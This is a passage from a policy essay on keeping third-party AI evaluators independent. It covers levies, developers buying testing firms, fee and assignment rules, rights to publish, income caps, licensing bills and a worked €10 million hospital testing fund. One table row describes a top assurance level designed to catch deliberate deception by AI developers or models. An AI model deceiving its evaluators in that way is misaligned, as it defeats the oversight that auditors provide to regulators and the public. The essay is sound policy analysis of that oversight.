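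A levy reintroduces the risk of funder capture, since ministers may appoint the board and can lower the ceiling. But it frees philanthropic money for work that no law requires. Brundage and colleagues say alternatives to payment by the inspected company should be explored urgently. A levy in one jurisdiction would be a good place to start.

### When an AI company buys the checker

An evaluator can follow every funding rule and then sell itself to a client. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit. But if an assurance firm's owners saw even a 1% chance of selling it to a client for $5 billion, that chance would be worth $50 million to them, far more than most audit fees.

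Other firms have accepted offers. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, a start-up whose software tests AI applications for security flaws. The software was to remain open source, so anyone could keep using and adapting the code. But OpenAI would decide which new tests its paid staff write, including tests that might expose flaws in OpenAI's own models.

Two months earlier, the consultancy Accenture had announced the purchase of Faculty, a London AI company that had worked on model testing for the UK AI Security Institute. It isn't clear what has happened to that work. Accenture is now also one of Anthropic's evaluators, so the same group could test a model for both a government and the model's developer. After a sale like this, the government keeps any tests it owns, but the people who know how to improve them work for the buyer.

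## Rules that protect a funded evaluator

A publicly funded firm that tests AI needs rules that let it report bad results, both for a vendor's product and for a product that its own funder has promoted. Most of the safeguards below help much more with one of these cases than with the other.

| Safeguard | Protects mainly against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the client assigns the evaluator | Client capture | An office to run the assignments |
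| Fixed fees | Client capture | Too much money for easy jobs, too little for hard ones |
| Back-checks | Client capture, and funder capture if the funder can't block them | Perhaps half the price of an evaluation each |
| A right to publish | Both | Legal work and warier companies |
| Multi-year money | Funder capture | A weak firm is harder to drop |
| A cap on income from one source | Both | Firms turn down work they could do well |
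| A ban on consulting for inspected companies | Client capture | Lost income, which evaluation fees must replace |
| Waiting periods for staff | Client capture | Fewer recruits |
| Terms that apply if the firm is sold | Client capture | A lower price for the owners |

### Assignment, fees and back-checks

Random assignment was one of the reforms that together made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) suggests a less random system for American "independent verification organizations", officially approved private bodies that would check AI systems. AI companies would pay into a compulsory fund, and evaluators would bid for each job with a written test plan. A committee would reject the technically weak bids, compare prices among the rest, and either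 rotate the work or pick a winner. The company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but it couldn't choose a replacement.

A committee that assigns evaluators can send an X-ray model to a specialist in medical images, but it can also quietly pass over a firm whose last report embarrassed the people who appointed the committee. A lottery among firms already qualified in medical images keeps most of the benefit of matching expertise to the model without letting anyone pass over a firm this way. The lottery works badly if only two firms qualify, because the vendor then knows its evaluator will be one of the two and has reason to stay on good terms with both.

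A fixed fee stops a vendor from paying extra for a favourable report, but the firm can still profit by doing less work. If €150,000 pays for 100 days of work and the firm stops after 60, it keeps €60,000 for work it didn't do. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore pay in stages: when the firm has collected its data, when it delivers evidence that someone else can inspect, and when it submits the report. The fund's administrator would not need to see the findings, and an administrator who hasn't seen them can't punish the firm for them. Paying in stages doesn't fix a fee that is too low, which was part of the trouble with England's council audits.

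Back-checks protect against funder capture only if the funder can't stop them. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside a reserve for repeat tests that neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto. They also suggest proficiency tests like those in forensic laboratories, ideally hidden in an evaluator's routine work so that nobody knows which cases are simulated. The obvious risk is that the same few firms could end up checking each other, and a firm that expects a rival to recheck its work soon has a good reason to be lenient with that rival. A university laboratory that doesn't compete for evaluations would be a safer choice.

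### The right to publish

Raji and colleagues give two examples of how companies can use audits for publicity. The hiring-software company HireVue hired the consultancy ORCAA for an audit and then managed how the public heard about it. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups "according to" a method from the American Civil Liberties Union, but did not mention the legal disputes over where it got its photographs. So an evaluator's right to publish should include the right to correct a company's account of the findings.

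Recent proposals disagree about how much of an evaluator's findings the public should see. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, want evaluators who work inside a developer to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact narrowly defined sensitive information, but not findings just because it disliked them. The evaluator would say whether the redactions mattered to its conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the company and the evaluator's overseer. The public would get a statement of the scope, the overall result and the limitations, plus anonymous totals across many evaluations.

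For the X-ray model, the outcome would then depend on how specific the "limitations" were. "Performance may vary with equipment" is too vague to protect anyone. A hospital needs to know that the model misses too many cancers on scans from portable machines, and I would not expect a court to treat that statement as disclosing a trade secret.

A small firm with the right to publish may still be afraid to use it. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors usually have far less money than AI developers. A company whose share price fell after a critical report could sue, and an auditor who fears this may avoid auditing the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. A public funder could also promise to pay for their legal defence.

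Companies can also weaken a report by withholding records. Kalkar and colleagues would make "insufficient evidence" a valid result, and Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw unfavourable conclusions from an unexplained refusal. Either rule would give the vendor less reason to hide the scanner data.

### Multi-year money and income caps

Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. The board's money comes from an irrevocable trust, into which the company paid $130 million during the first six years. Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, but Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. The protection therefore weakens as the money runs down.

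A four-year public contract worth €400,000 a year gives a firm little security if the ministry can cancel it with 30 days' notice. The contract should list the few reasons for ending it early, such as fraud or repeated failures on back-checks. The ministry may then have to put up with a mediocre firm for four years.

An income cap limits how much any one payer can hurt a firm. In other kinds of auditing, according to Brundage and colleagues, a client usually counts as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. They doubt that these limits would suit frontier AI. A firm needs at least seven clients to keep each one at or below 15%, and at least ten to keep each at or below 10%. If a law covers eight developers and each hires one auditor, only one firm could meet the 15% limit from those audits alone, and none could meet the 10% limit.

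The other firms would need different work, such as testing hospital software. That would be good for their independence, but it would exclude a small team that only knows frontier models. A higher cap for a firm's first few years would help such a team.

Caps also don't cover benefits that don't appear as income, such as free use of a developer's models or continued access, which can be worth a great deal to an evaluator. A cap should count ministries of the same government together, because a firm that gets 12% of its income from each of three ministries depends on that government for 36%.

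### Consulting, job offers and takeovers

Kalkar and colleagues would bar AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, much as American law does with accountants. The evaluator could still describe a fault and the evidence that would show the vendor had fixed it. For example, it could report that the X-ray model misses 15% of cancers on portable scans and ask for a retest on 200 new scans, but it couldn't charge the vendor for retraining the model.

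A firm can get around such a ban through a sister company, or by offering its services after the report is out. The ban should cover affiliates and continue for a year or two after the evaluation.

An engineer at an assurance firm who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to evaluate it leniently. A compulsory 12-month wait between the two jobs makes the move less attractive. Charnock and colleagues suggest such waiting periods to protect developers' secrets, so developers may not object much.

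Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them have worked for the companies that build the models. Brundage and colleagues would let a recent employee do narrow technical work as a subcontractor, but not lead the audit, where a long waiting period after leaving the company would exclude too many people. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit. This rule is needed as well as the waiting period, because someone who left a developer three years ago may still hold €1 million of its stock and have no easy way to sell it.

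These proposals appear to include little about the sale of an evaluator, even though OpenAI has agreed to buy one testing start-up and Accenture has announced the purchase of another firm. A funder could require notice of any sale, end the firm's evaluations of the buyer and its rivals, and keep copies of every test it paid for. But a developer could hire the evaluation team without buying the company, so the terms should also apply when most of the named staff leave for the same employer.

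### From an oversight board to assurance levels

Many of these ideas go back to 2022, when Raji and colleagues proposed an audit oversight board for AI. They had compared audit systems by how each one chooses its targets, keeps auditors independent, protects their access and legal position, sets professional standards, and acts on the results. Recent proposals mostly add detail to these ideas. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke a firm's accreditation. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members.

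The newer proposals, though, are mainly about professional firms with contracts, and some of the earlier focus on outsiders has been lost. Raji and colleagues were especially interested in outsiders such as journalists, academics and community groups, who found many of the best-known faults in AI systems without an invitation.

AEF-1, a standard that evaluators wrote for themselves in 2025, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It is associated with the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, Transluce and SecureBio. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, payment must not depend on the result, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. The evaluator should be free to choose its methods, and readers should learn who did the evaluation, what it covered, and what limits applied to access and publication.

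These are sensible minimum conditions, but as described here, they would apparently let a firm earn 90% of its income from one developer as long as it disclosed this. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied the standard to twelve projects and three joint testing exercises, and found it an imperfect match for some of them because it was designed for evaluations of developers' systems. The researchers couldn't see the contracts, so they had to judge independence from outward signs.

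In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues went further and tied independence rules to four levels of assurance:

| Level | Length and access | Independence rules | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing from outside | Standard disclosure of conflicts | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months, with internal documents and interviews | Waiting periods, varied income, disclosed terms | $1 million or more |
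| 3, high | Several years, with access to all models and decisions | Payment from someone other than the company | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous, designed to catch deliberate deception | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

They call the costs very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think level 3 might become possible in early 2027.

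The company may therefore pay its own auditor at both levels that Brundage and colleagues consider achievable soon. This seems backwards, because a level 1 auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it and so has the least evidence with which to resist pressure. Someone other than the company can pay for a three-week test as easily as for a three-year one, and METR's donors already do. Brundage and colleagues call for progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, but the Illinois law, signed in July 2026, still has developers choose and pay their own auditors.

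The Ada Lovelace Institute focused on buyers. Its proposals for certification subsidies and shared definitions would bring evaluators more customers but would do little to protect evaluators from those customers.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes technology companies, focuses on the assurance profession in *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*. The paper recommends a skills framework, regular competence checks, a public register of members, and procedures for complaints and whistleblowers. It also recommends that overseers publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases, and asks funders to support independent assurers, especially non-profits.

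Its most useful suggestion may be that professional associations consider requiring members to let overseers see client information. Without such a requirement, an assurance firm can refuse to show a back-checker its files on the grounds that they are confidential. But an association of assurers shouldn't be the only body that disciplines them. American accountants relied on reviews by their peers until Enron collapsed. Britain's new consortium is also starting with a voluntary code, which binds only the assurers that sign it.

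Evaluators helped to write several of these proposals. People from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote the January 2026 paper, and some of Kalkar's colleagues work for evaluation organisations. Their knowledge of where the pressure comes from is valuable, but they also benefit from rules that create work for established evaluators.

### Should evaluators need a licence?

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues say the bill's threshold for government action is an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

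Other American laws and bills differ widely on who approves evaluators:

| Law or bill | Who approves evaluators | Must developers use one? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | A state agency | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted May 2026 | A state department, for up to five in a pilot | No |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Nobody | Yes, every year |
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Mainly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed | Yes, twice a year |
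| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced July 2026 | Commerce Department | Yes, twice a year |

California also passed a companion law, AB 1405, under which AI auditors must register with the state by 2029.

The case for a licence is clearest where audits are compulsory. A developer that must hire an auditor, but would rather not learn about problems, could choose a firm that two friends set up last month. If that firm charges $50,000 for three days of interviews, a serious evaluator can't compete on price. Licensing keeps such firms out, and the threat of losing a licence gives the remaining firms a reason to be honest. However, Gujarat's regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, and that threat alone didn't stop false reports.

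Licences can also protect the firms that already have them. Suppose the paperwork, insurance and security checks cost $300,000. That is 1% of annual revenue for a $30 million consultancy and 30% for a $1 million start-up. Regulators may also ask for a track record, which a new firm can't get without clients. Kalkar and colleagues would reduce this problem by asking less of small firms and licensing each one only for the work it can do, so that a specialist in classroom software needn't prove it can test cyberattacks.

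The danger of a state veto is harder to remove. Both federal bills would have the Commerce Department or its testing centre issue the licences. An official who disliked an evaluator's reports could exercise a veto by delaying its licence renewal, without altering the reports. The Great American AI Act would also protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so a patient harmed by a careless evaluation would have to rely on the licensing office to act.

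Anthropic has an interest here, since a company gains from being free to choose who evaluates it. But without a licensing requirement, no official could shut out METR for criticising Anthropic or a model the government uses.

A reasonable compromise would require a licence only for audits that the law demands. The licensing body could be a non-profit with published criteria and a right of appeal, like ABET, which accredits American engineering degrees. Anyone could still do other tests of AI and publish the results without permission. An evaluator that was refused a licence would lose income, which is serious, but it could keep publishing its findings.

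### An illustration: a €10 million fund

Suppose a health ministry sets aside €10 million over four years to test AI products that public hospitals use or want to buy. The prices are also invented, and are the same as in the earlier examples.

| Purpose | What it buys | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 8 grants of €250,000 for tests that anyone may use | €2,000,000 |
| Evaluations | 40 at €150,000 | €6,000,000 |
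| Back-checks | 10 at €75,000 | €750,000 |
| Reserve | 6 further re-tests at €75,000, after updates or disputes | €450,000 |
| Administration | €200,000 a year | €800,000 |
| Total | | €10,000,000 |

The evaluation budget would cover far fewer frontier models. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, it would buy perhaps ten to twenty level 1 audits.

The ministry pays the whole €10 million at the start into a trust run by an administrator outside the ministry. Hospitals' purchase contracts require vendors to cooperate. For the methods grants, one committee chooses the projects and a separate one reviews the results. The fund copies this arrangement from the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US government and carmakers.

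Each year the fund evaluates the five products that hospitals use on the most patients and five others that it draws at random, so the ministry can't steer evaluators away from a product it favours. A second draw assigns each product to one of six qualified firms, leaving out any firm that has a conflict of interest or already has two evaluations that year. A third draw picks a quarter of the finished evaluations for a back-check by a university laboratory that isn't one of the six.

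Every firm signs the same contract:

- It receives three payments of €50,000, for the data, the evidence and the report, whatever the result.
- It publishes the report 30 days after the vendor receives it. The vendor can correct facts and ask an arbitrator to redact trade secrets, but neither the vendor nor the ministry can delay publication.
- It gets at most 30% of its income from the fund, or 50% in its first two years.
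- It and its affiliates sell no advice to the vendor for two years before or after the evaluation, and the lead evaluator takes no job there for 12 months.
- If a vendor buys the firm or hires most of its evaluation team, the fund reassigns unfinished work and keeps the tests and records.
- The administrator can end the contract only for reasons it lists, and the ministry can't end it at all.

One of the three indicators the fund publishes for each firm is the share of its evaluations that found a serious fault. When vendors choose their evaluators, this share is hard to interpret, because a strict firm may attract the vendors with the best products. Random assignment largely solves that problem, but chance can still distort the share when a firm has done few evaluations. If 30% of products have a serious fault, an honest and competent firm with seven evaluations has about an 8% chance of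 being assigned no faulty products. With six such firms, there is about a 40% chance that this will happen to at least one. The fund should therefore examine a firm that never finds a serious fault more closely, rather than penalize it automatically.

Another indicator is how often a re-test reverses a firm's conclusion, in either direction. Ten random re-tests across six firms are too few to rank the firms, so the fund should publish the reason for each reversal. Missing a fault on portable machines is much worse if the fault appears in the firm's own data than if finding it required a cleverer test.

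The last indicator is income by source. An evaluator would name every payer that supplies more than 5% of its income, give the amount each one paid, and estimate the value of any free computing it receives. METR's donor list, for example, would need amounts as well as names.

The fund's weakest point is its end date. By the fourth year, all six firms will want the ministry to pay for another round, which would be worth about €1 million to each. If one of them finds a serious fault in the X-ray model that the ministry has promised to every hospital, and the finding makes renewal 10 percentage points less likely, each firm loses an expected €100,000. Random assignment doesn't help, because any firm assigned the X-ray model would face the same loss, and the other five would also prefer that it keep quiet.

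The university laboratory gives some protection, provided it doesn't expect work from the next fund either. Parliament, which hasn't promised the model to anyone, could also decide on renewal instead of the health ministry. But in many countries the government that made the promise controls a majority in parliament.
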